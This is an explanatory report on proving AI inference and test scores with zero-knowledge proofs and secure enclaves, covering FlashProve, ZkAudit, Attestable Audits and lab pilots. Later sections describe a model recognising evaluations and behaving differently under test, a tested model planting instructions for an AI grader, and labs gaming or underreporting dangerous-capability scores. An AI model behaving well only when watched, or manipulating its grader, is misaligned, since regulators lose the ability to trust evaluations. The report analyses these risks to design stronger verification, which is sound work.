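In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, one of the first systems that could prove the inference of a large language model. For a model with 13 billion weights, it produced a proof smaller than 200 KB in under 15 minutes. zkLLM introduced an efficient way to use lookup tables on GPUs and a proof designed for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.

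FlashProve's model is about 30 times larger than zkLLM's, but it uses a similar number of weights for each token, so the two are more comparable than their sizes suggest. FlashProve takes 58 seconds for a single request, on a newer chip. Its 19 MB proofs are roughly a hundred times bigger, partly because it relies on hash functions where zkLLM uses elliptic curves. Hash-based proofs should withstand a large quantum computer, which could break elliptic curves, and Anthropic also claims this advantage for FlashProve. That makes the larger proofs reasonable for a regulator who wants to keep evidence for decades.

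Other systems have been much slower. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on one processor core, without describing how its developers measured this. The open-source system VerInf has also produced a proof for Maverick:

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
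|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per request of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | 17 seconds per request on 24 threads |

Some of the gap in proving time comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100. The two systems also didn't prove exactly the same task. Hardware can't explain why the proof is about 5,000 times smaller. The difference in checking time matters most to a regulator, and checking VerInf's proof took longer than making it, which makes the proof much less useful.

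DeepProve, from 2026, aims to prove every token of a reply from an untrusted cloud server, whereas many earlier systems covered only part of the process. FlashProve can now prove every token too, within its short window. The startup Attestable announced a competing system in August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. According to noze, Attestable's system handles windows of about 16,000 tokens, 16 times as many as FlashProve, but it also needs integer matrix multiplications, and the company labels its speed measurements alpha results.

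Accepting weaker guarantees can make proving even faster. In one approach, the prover commits to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and opens only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. This reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A cheating prover might pass any single check, so the method works best for repeated audits with a heavy penalty for anyone caught.

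### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Lean proofs show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean and is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is meant for everyday use. The two gave the same answer on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that the tests didn't include. A cautious regulator could run the Lean program on a sample of the proofs it receives, or on any that matter in a dispute.

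According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the three versions of the system (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) all match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to confirm that the definitions describe the right thing. If the definitions left out the check on the router, for instance, Lean would accept a valid proof about a slightly different model. Anthropic provides an interactive viewer to help people read the statements.

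That reading is a substantial job. The proof-system company Succinct says in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean, though it found this much easier than checking every argument in a paper by hand. Succinct has also encountered the method's limits. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug in one of the company's proof systems. A project to verify that system's core components in Lean had established strong security properties of certain parts.

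No Lean proofs cover the program that makes FlashProve's proofs, so people have to audit it in the usual way. This matters more to the lab than to the regulator. The regulator's checking program rejects false claims however the prover made them, but the lab relies on the prover software to hide its weights. If that software reused random numbers that should have been fresh, its proofs could leak information about the weights and still pass every check. The zero-knowledge theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a prover that follows the protocol.

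### What a valid proof leaves open

The most obvious current limit is length. The 1,024-token window holds about 750 English words, including the prompt. That is enough for a short question and answer, but not for a long document or an AI agent that works on a software project for hours.

The published tests also checked that each token had the highest score. Many chatbots instead choose at random among the likely tokens, to make their replies less repetitive. To prove such a reply, the provider would have to show that it made the random choices fairly. Otherwise it could try many random numbers and keep the reply it liked best. One solution would be to derive the random numbers from a value that the provider and the customer choose together before the model starts.

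The verifier needs to know the model's whole input, which in a commercial product usually includes instructions the company adds before the customer's message. The company would have to reveal these or commit to them too. Filters that screen prompts and replies run outside the model, so a proof of inference doesn't show whether they were on.

Because the proof arrives after the reply, it can't stop an attack in progress. A customer may already have run malicious code by the time the proof fails, and secrets leaked in a reply can't be made secret again. The delay matters much less to a regulator, who is usually checking a company's past conduct.

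Anthropic suggests that regulators could keep a list of commitments to approved models and check that a provider was serving one of them. They could also check that a company had used its chips for inference while an agreement forbade it to train more powerful models. As 孙 points out, the proofs would show that the inference took place, but they could not rule out undisclosed training on other chips.

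A provider could also use the system to prove that a model failed at something. For example, before releasing new software, it could show that a model had used at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in the code and found none. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove that in about two and a half hours. Anyone checking the proof would still need to read the prompt, since a model with poor instructions can use a million tokens without looking in the right place.

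All these uses depend on everyone seeing the same commitment. A company that gave evaluators one commitment and customers another could serve them different models and still prove every reply. Publishing the commitment prevents this, as it does with the roots of exchanges' Merkle trees. An evaluator's results apply only to the exact weights behind the commitment. The company needs a new commitment after any fine-tuning, and even for a 4-bit copy of the same model.

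Finally, the commitment identifies the weights but doesn't describe them. If the committed model lies or explains how to make a nerve agent, FlashProve still produces a valid proof that the answer came from that model. The proof also doesn't verify the name a company gives the committed model, so a company could commit to a weak model and sell it as its best. Someone has to test a model to find out how it behaves, and proving a whole test means computing a proof for every question.

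## Proving a test score in zero knowledge

A lab that reports a score of 12 out of 200 on a virology test makes a claim about 200 answers and how they were marked. FlashProve can prove that the model produced each answer, and a further proof can cover the marking. Together, these proofs form an evaluation certificate, which shows that the weights behind a published commitment earned a particular score on the test. The regulator doesn't see the weights, and the lab can choose to hide the answers too.

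### From single answers to a certificate

The lab and the regulator would go through six steps:

1. Commit: the lab publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Fix the test: the test's owner, ideally not the lab, publishes a hash of the questions, the answer key, the prompt, the limit on answer length and the scoring rule.
3. Answer: the lab runs the model on all 200 questions and commits to the answers.
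4. Prove: for each answer, the lab proves that the committed weights produced it.
5. Aggregate: the lab makes one more proof, which shows that all 200 proofs are valid, that they refer to the same weights and that 12 answers match the key.
6. Connect: when the regulator later asks for a proof of an ordinary reply to a customer, it checks that the proof refers to the same commitment.

The counting in step 5 takes little computation, but a programmer can easily get it wrong. Suppose the questions are multiple choice. Let d be the model's answer minus the correct one, and let s be the mark, which should be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lab supplies an extra number t and proves that

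s = 1 − d·t and s·d = 0

If the answer is right, d is 0, so the first equation forces s to be 1. If the answer is wrong, d is not 0, so the second equation forces s to be 0, and the lab satisfies the first equation by choosing t = 1/d.

The first equation is needed for tests of dangerous knowledge, where the lab wants a low score. Without it, the lab could mark every right answer as wrong and still produce a valid proof. A programmer who expects labs to exaggerate their scores might miss this and include only the second equation, which stops a lab from counting wrong answers as right.

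*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) presented the first system that could certify scores for many kinds of model. It describes several ways to aggregate the proofs. The one that takes the least computation is to publish all of them together with the model's answers. Anyone can then calculate the score and look for patterns that the average hides, such as a face recognition system's higher accuracy on white men. But a rival could train a copycat model on the answers, and correct answers to virology questions may be dangerous to publish. A custom proof can reveal only the score, but it requires more computation and gives auditors more code to read.

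### The first systems

South and colleagues used ezkl, an open-source toolkit that turns a model into equations for a proof system. Their tests covered only very small models:

| Model | Number of weights | Time to prove one output |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds |
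| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |

At these speeds, proving the digit classifier's answers to a standard set of 10,000 images would take 50 minutes. Each nanoGPT output is a single token, so proving a 1,000-token answer would take 32 days on one machine, though several machines could work on different tokens at once. Proving an output takes longer for nanoGPT than for the larger image generator because proving time depends on the number of operations, and nanoGPT performs about four times as many.

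For step 6, South and colleagues let users challenge a reply after receiving it. They acknowledge that passing a challenge shows only that the committed model can produce the reply, not that it actually produced the one the user received. That matters for one-word replies, since a cheaper model might easily have given the same answer, but two different models are very unlikely to write the same 500 words.

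*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that starts by proving how the model was trained. The lab commits to every training example, uses public random numbers to set the order of the examples, and proves each update to the weights. It then publishes a commitment to the finished model. After that, a user can propose any calculation on the hidden data and weights, such as a test score, and the lab returns the result with a proof.

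Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost $0.42 for a rough estimate from 600 samples, and $10.59 for a finer one from 14,979. Comparing 1,020 training photographs with a copyright holder's picture cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how different training would have changed the recommendations, so the lab had to train the model twice and prove both runs. The researchers point out that large American companies pay an average of $13 million for a financial audit. This comparison understates what ZkAudit would cost those companies, because their AI models are often far larger than a film recommender.

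### How a company would organise the work

A company needs a routine for producing such proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called ZKMLOps, using the example of a bank that has to convince an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

When the auditor's request arrives, a software architect and a machine learning engineer write a short specification. It records the audit's purpose, the model and lifecycle stage being audited, the chosen proof system and its properties, and the reasons for accepting that system's weaknesses. The bank in the example accepts a proof system that a large quantum computer could break, because the result will matter for only five to ten years. Software then runs the setup, distributes the keys, generates the proof and verifies it, checking at each stage that the necessary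 files exist.

The regulator approves a set of test inputs beforehand, and the bank commits to them in a Merkle tree. Each proof shows that its input is in the tree, so the bank can't substitute easier cases. The auditor combines the result with other evidence, such as where the test inputs came from, before deciding whether the bank complies.

ZKMLOps added about half a second to each audit. Proofs took well under a second for two small models for tabular data, and about 7.8 seconds for each of five image classifiers with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights. The five times are almost identical because the software padded all five classifiers to the same size, so they are little help in estimating proof times for larger models.

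The commitment covers the equations and rounding settings as well as the weights. A lab that updates its model weekly would need a new certificate each time, or a rule about which updates are too small to matter. The proofs don't show that the certified model is the one in daily use, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". They suggest closing it with enclave attestation or a log that links every input and output to the commitment.

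### What a large test would cost

FlashProve makes it possible to estimate how long proving a modern language model's test score would take. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. At the 110 tokens a second that Razzaq reports, proving them would take about 25 hours on one H100. An evaluation of AI agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, might use a billion tokens. Proving those would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on 100 GPUs.

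Those figures hold only if the rate stays the same for longer texts. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens would leave only 24 for the question in the first example, and an agent's record of its work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Longer texts also take more computation per token, because a model's attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured this effect with a different proof system. That system took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove a single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total. Those two measurements imply that it would prove a 131,072-token text at about nine tokens a second. The table applies these rates to the two evaluations at $2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the price implied by Solberg's cost figures.

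| Evaluation | Tokens per second | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, FlashProve | 110 | 25 | $63 |
| A billion agent tokens, if FlashProve's rate held | 110 | 2,500 | $6,300 |
| A billion agent tokens in texts of 16,384, Sable | 41 | 6,700 | $17,000 |
| A billion agent tokens in texts of 131,072, extrapolated from Sable | 9 | 30,000 | $75,000 |

These are rough estimates because the two systems ran different models on different GPUs. A proof for a model with ten times as many active weights would cost about ten times as much. Even so, the price would be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

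Sable has a more serious drawback for this purpose. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which a lab would reach by certifying a 10,000-question test twice. A lab with secret weights would need something like FlashProve with a much longer window.

Random checks reduce the proving work here too, as they do with a log of customers' replies. If the lab had falsified 1% of the marks, proving 600 randomly chosen answers out of the 10,000 would have a 99.8% chance of exposing at least one false mark, and would take about an hour and a half on one GPU.

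In agent evaluations, a proof of inference doesn't show that the agent's tools returned genuine results, and more computing power wouldn't change that. When an agent runs a command, the result becomes part of the model's input, which the proof takes as given. A lab that wanted a low score could return an error message for every command and then produce a valid proof that the model failed the task. South and colleagues note a similar problem with tests in which a model writes programs, where a full proof would also have to show that the programs ran correctly. It would be simpler for the regulator to run the tools on its own computer and sign each result.

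### Why a low score proves less than a high one

One successful run can prove that a model has an ability. A lab can try as many prompts as it likes to show that its model can answer 150 of the 200 virology questions, and it needs only one valid certificate. But to show that the model can't answer more than 20, it would have to rule out every prompt, every tool and every way of dividing up the work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible prompts of just 50 tokens.

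A certificate of a low score shows only that the model failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one limit on the length of its answers. This makes it much harder to prove that a model is not dangerous than to prove that it is accurate. A hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays will probably use it as the lab recommends, so a test with the recommended prompt is a fair guide to how accurate it will be there. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for whatever prompt works best, and that prompt may succeed where the tested one failed.

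The lab could choose those conditions to make the model fail. It might allow only 100 tokens per answer, which leaves no room for reasoning, or withhold a search tool that any criminal would have. The test's owner should therefore fix the conditions in step 2. A regulator could also give outside experts, say, 500 hours to find better prompts, then have the lab prove the highest score they achieved. The certificate would then be evidence of a serious search, though its value would depend on how good the experts were.

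Retraining is harder to cover. Someone who steals the weights can train the model further on virology papers, and the certificate doesn't apply to the retrained model. The lab could retrain a copy and test it, but the regulator would want to know that the lab had made a real effort to train it. ZkAudit's proofs of training could in principle show which data the lab used and how many updates it made. So far they work on models about 100,000 times smaller than the one in the FlashProve tests.

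### Valid proofs of misleading scores

Training on leaked questions can distort a score even when everyone accepts the test conditions, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to game a test would pass all their checks. The regulator can prevent this by revealing the questions only after the lab has committed to its weights. But the lab's own machines have to process the questions to make the proofs, so the lab will know them when it trains its next model. Zero-knowledge proofs protect only the prover's secrets, while an enclave can also protect the verifier's.

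If the test is public, the regulator would want to know whether its questions were in the training data. ZkAudit's copyright audit could be adapted to check this by comparing each training document with a test question instead of a copyrighted image. The audit costs about ten cents per item, so checking a billion documents would cost about $100 million, and it might still miss a reworded question.

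A lab can also run the test many times and certify only the run it likes. Random word choice makes a chatbot's score vary from run to run. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, independently. It will average 20 right answers, and will score 12 or fewer in about 3% of runs. If the lab runs the test 100 times, there is a 96% chance that at least one score will be that low. The extra runs take relatively little computation because the lab only has to prove the run it publishes. As with a single random reply, the regulator can help choose the random numbers, and it should allow only one attempt. The lab must not be able to start again with a slightly altered model, so the regulator should also keep a public record of every commitment submitted for testing.

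Many tests need someone to judge written answers, and labs often use another AI model for this. The certificate must then include a proof of the grader's work, which takes more computation, and the grader's weights need a commitment too. A valid proof shows that the grader gave a certain mark but not that the mark was right. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of bad answers would give a model that got all 200 questions wrong credit for about 10 of them. It might also fail a correct answer in an unusual format, or follow an instruction that the tested model put in its answer. Human experts should therefore mark a random sample of the same answers, and the regulator should choose the grader, since a lab could pick one whose errors favor its model.

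A model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model acts as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

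South and colleagues call it the "Volkswagen scenario" when a company certifies a safe model but serves customers a different one. Linking the certificate to the deployed model prevents this. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, however, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the engine ran. The cars on the road had the same software as the cars in the laboratory. Similarly, a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test would have the same commitment in testing and deployment, and every proof about it would be valid.

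A regulator could make tests harder to recognise by sending its questions through ordinary customer accounts and asking afterwards for proofs of the replies. This would work for short questions, but not for elaborate agent tasks that don't resemble customer requests. It also wouldn't help with a model that had learned to treat every virology question as a possible test.

### OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits

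On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

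To calculate it, someone gives the model a text and records the probability p that it assigned to each token before seeing it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pn)^(1/n)

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

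Perplexity is one of the easiest test scores to prove because the model reads a fixed text once, without tools, a grader or random choices. At FlashProve's rate, a text of 10 million tokens would take about 25 GPU-hours. The FlashProve tests confirmed only which token had the highest score, so a perplexity proof would also have to cover the token probabilities. Other proof systems already handle the calculation that turns scores into probabilities, though.

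Under such an agreement, though, a lab that wants to avoid the safeguard requirement has to prove that its model is not too good, and the lab can easily make the model look worse. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%. If the lab halves the scores from which the model calculates these probabilities, they become 75% and 25%. The perplexity on that token rises from 1.11 to 1.33, but the right token is still the likeliest, so a model that always picks the likeliest token gives the same answers. A regulator could undo this trick by trying different scalings and using the lowest perplexity. It would be harder to detect a model that the lab had trained to predict that kind of text badly.

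Rounding can have the same effect even when the lab is honest. When Solberg converted a model with 32 billion weights to whole numbers for Sable, the model's perplexity rose by 8.3%. Converted versions of two newer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A lab could truthfully certify a converted model just inside the limit while using an original that was over it. The agreement would have to either require labs to run the version they certify or set the limit with a margin for rounding.

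The labs would also need to agree on a text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's own code, a measurement other labs can't repeat without that code. A neutral body could instead collect text written after all the labs had committed to their weights. It should measure uncertainty per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. A model that splits a passage into 250 tokens with a perplexity of 4 predicts it as well as one that splits it into 200 tokens with a perplexity of 5.66.

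Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, which can make it better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

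Better proofs could prevent some of the gaming, such as a lab reporting a false figure or testing the wrong model, but they can't resolve Kaplan's other two objections. If a lab certifies a model's perplexity and then trains it with reinforcement learning for six months, the certificate is still true, but only of the old weights. A new certificate for the finished model might show the same perplexity even though the model could now do work it couldn't do before. The agreement would therefore need tests of what the finished model can do, and a lab trying to stay under a limit on those tests would again have to prove that its model lacks an ability.

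## Attestable Audits: running the test inside an enclave

To prove a test score in zero knowledge, the lab has to process the auditor's questions on its own machines, so the test does not stay secret. An enclave can protect both sides because the lab and the auditor each send it encrypted files, and only the result comes out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed such a protocol at the University of Cambridge and tried it on a small language model (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

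*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that if evaluators lack privacy protection, outsiders may struggle to trust their independence or their results.

### The protocol

Suppose an auditor wants to put the 200 virology questions to a lab's model without showing them to the lab.

1. Agree on the test: the auditor and the regulator settle the questions and the program that asks and marks them. The lab sees neither.
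2. Start the enclave: the enclave loads public software and creates a fresh pair of keys. It publishes an attestation report that includes the public key, and the private key never leaves it. Everyone can see the report, and anyone can rebuild the software to check the measurement.
3. Load the weights: the lab checks the report and encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor and the machine's operator see scrambled data.
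4. Load the test: the auditor makes the same check and sends the questions and the marking program in the same way. This time the lab and the operator see scrambled data.
5. Run the test: the enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the marking program can't tamper with the rest of the enclave's software. Nobody outside sees the questions or the answers.
6. Publish: the enclave signs a report that ties one overall score to a hash of the weights and a hash of the test, then shuts down. The score and the report go into a public register.

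The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise, the machine's operator could substitute its own key, decrypt the weights the lab sends, and pass them on to the enclave without anyone noticing.

The signature also has to cover the score. Schnabl and colleagues describe it that way, but in their pseudocode the signing step takes only the hashes of the model and the test. This is probably a slip, since the corresponding step for customers' replies does include the reply. If a programmer copied the pseudocode literally, the enclave would sign genuine reports that could accompany any score.

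The operator can't change a score, but it could cut the network connection before a bad one reaches the register. The enclave publishes its first report before it receives any weights, so a register that kept those reports would show that someone had started an audit and not finished it, though not which model they were testing.

Enclaves also avoid several difficulties of zero-knowledge proofs. They can run the lab's ordinary floating-point model, pick tokens at random and use a second model as a grader. If the tools in an agent test also run inside the enclave, the lab can't feed the agent false error messages.

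### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They tested Llama 3.1 with its 8 billion weights stored in 4-bit form to save memory. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores. The team gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke offensive replies).

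The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model at 16-bit precision on a data-centre GPU. The team doesn't give a total running time, but the typical summary was 38 tokens long, so writing 500 of them would have taken nearly three hours.

Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is too low for the enclave because it compares the GPU with ordinary CPU cores outside the enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. The enclave slowed the four cores by only 10%, but it more than doubled the cost per token because the team had to rent a larger machine.

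At that price, the test with 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would cost $580. That is about nine times the estimate for proving it with FlashProve, which handles a model 50 times larger. Enclaves are therefore cheap only on machines with confidential GPUs, which extend the protected area to the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected these GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and later measurements found it to be far lower.

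### PAL*M: attesting how a model was made

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation from tests to other stages of a model's lifecycle. The system can sign a report that a given model was trained on a given dataset, that a smaller model is a compressed copy of a larger one, or that a reply came from a particular model in a particular conversation. Each report contains hashes of the inputs and outputs, so a verifier can chain reports together, for example from a dataset to a fine-tuned model to one of its replies.

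Training datasets are often too big for the enclave's protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that the machine's operator controls. If the enclave hashed the whole dataset first and read it again during training, the operator could replace some records between the two reads.

PAL*M instead hashes each record as the training program reads it and multiplies the hashes together. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in whatever order the program reads them, which matters because training usually shuffles its data. If the operator swaps the last record for one that hashes to 11, the product becomes 165. The real system works modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find different records with the same product. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the operator can't deliver record 8 when the program requests record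 2.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured PAL*M on an Intel server with one Nvidia H100 in confidential mode:

| Task | Model | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions in memory | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |
| Training, data on disk | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
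| Fine-tuning, data on disk | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| One reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Conversation with 50 prompts | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Attesting a single reply took so long mainly because the system had to hash the whole 15 GB model first. In a longer conversation, it does this only once. Producing the signed reports usually took about a second.

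The machine ran in protected mode in both columns, so the differences show only what PAL*M adds. All the tests used a single GPU. Training spread over many machines, which is how labs make their largest models, remains future work.

### Certifying a program that stays secret

If the software in an enclave is secret, a verifier can't rebuild it to check the measurement, and learns only that a program with a certain hash is running. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to learn more. (The title differs from the Cambridge team's by one letter.)

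A second enclave runs an auditing program whose code is public. It reads the secret program, performs a published list of checks, and signs a report with the results and a hash of what it read. A separate tool by Hugenroth and colleagues links this source code to the finished program. When a customer later connects to the secret program, they can compare its hash with the one in the report to confirm that the program passed the checks, without seeing any of it.

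The same method could cover a model's weights. The auditing enclave would run a benchmark on them and sign the score, and an open-source server would later report the hash of the weights it had loaded. Imamura only sketches this case. The prototype, running inside an Intel enclave, checked a Python script's syntax and scanned it for common security mistakes with Bandit. It produced a valid signed report, but Imamura gives no timings.

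As with zero-knowledge certificates, a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable reports, so Imamura advises customers to say in advance which checks they require.

### The cost on newer GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. The machine had eight B200 GPUs, from the generation after the H100. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in finding a low overhead, but they also report the unfavorable results.

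Protection reduced the speed of answering prompts by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but often by 30 to 40% with standard software. The difference comes mostly from how the processor communicates with the GPU. In protected mode, each command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands and copying finished tokens in the background.

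A model spread over several GPUs also has to encrypt the traffic between them, and software can't remove the resulting slowdown. For a model with 229 billion weights on eight GPUs, the slowdown was 14% for outputs of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for outputs of 2,048. A multiple-choice test, where the model reads a long question and writes one letter, would probably be closer to the higher figure. Training was 10 to 13% slower in the standard 16-bit format.

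| System | What it ran | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on four processor cores | 10% slower, and 2.2 times the cost per token |
| PAL*M | MMLU tests of models with 4 to 8 billion weights, on one H100 | 1 to 11% of the running time, beyond the cost of protected mode |
| Asad and Grunseid's tests | Models with up to 397 billion weights, on one to eight B200s | About 1 to 3% when well configured, 30 to 40% with standard software |
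| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion weights, on one H100 | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model |

The model with 229 billion weights generated about 2,420 tokens a second on four protected GPUs. It would finish a 10-million-token test in about 4.6 GPU-hours, and protection would account for roughly four minutes of that. FlashProve would need about 25 GPU-hours for the proofs alone. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, but even a badly configured enclave takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof.

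*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) uses enclaves partly because zero-knowledge proofs were "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. FlashProve has since made them practical for short texts. A regulator who distrusts the hardware could run the full test in an enclave and ask for zero-knowledge proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, as long as the enclave and the proofs use the same integer version of the model.

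The largest models may still not fit on one machine. Eight B200s together have about 1.5 TB of usable memory, and the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, so a lab would have to spread such a model over several machines. But in protected mode the GPUs can't exchange data directly with the network, so data sent between machines takes a slower route through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time this adds.

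### Tests with real labs

The non-profit OpenMined, which develops the privacy software PySyft, has run pilots with two AI companies. The first, in 2024, was with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

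Each side first uploaded fake files in the same format as its real ones. A researcher used the fake files to write the test program, and both organisations read and signed it before the enclave ran it on the real files. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would take much longer for a test with thousands of lines of code.

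In the second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, both the model's weights and the test prompts were private. Its technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

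The enclave was an H100 machine in Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), gives no scores or costs.

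The pilot shows that a large company will put a proprietary model through this process. It is weaker evidence that the process would work against a company that wanted to cheat, since Google took part voluntarily and owned the cloud. The US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and to draw on the results when it develops voluntary standards.

### Whether the tested weights are the deployed ones

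A lab could still test one model in the enclave and serve its customers another, and the announcement of the Gemini pilot does not describe any measure that would rule this out.

Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from enclaves as well. When the lab loads a model, the enclave hashes it, compares the hash with the one in the public register, and shuts down if they differ. Each customer then gets a signed report that links the prompt and the reply to the tested model and its score. A customer who receives dangerous instructions from a model with a good safety score can give this report to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

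The lab would have to run its whole service in protected mode, which looks practical if the overhead is a few per cent. The check would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying last month's version.

The protocol deliberately allows the tested model to differ from the deployed one. If the full model is too big for the testing enclave, the lab can compress it in an enclave that signs a statement linking the two versions, then test the compressed copy and deploy the original. In the prototype, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, and the 16-bit version on the GPU answered 58.9%. The two also had different limits on text length, which explains part of the difference. A compressed copy might fail virology questions that the original can answer, so the regulator should insist on a test of the version that customers use.

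### Whether the test can leak the weights

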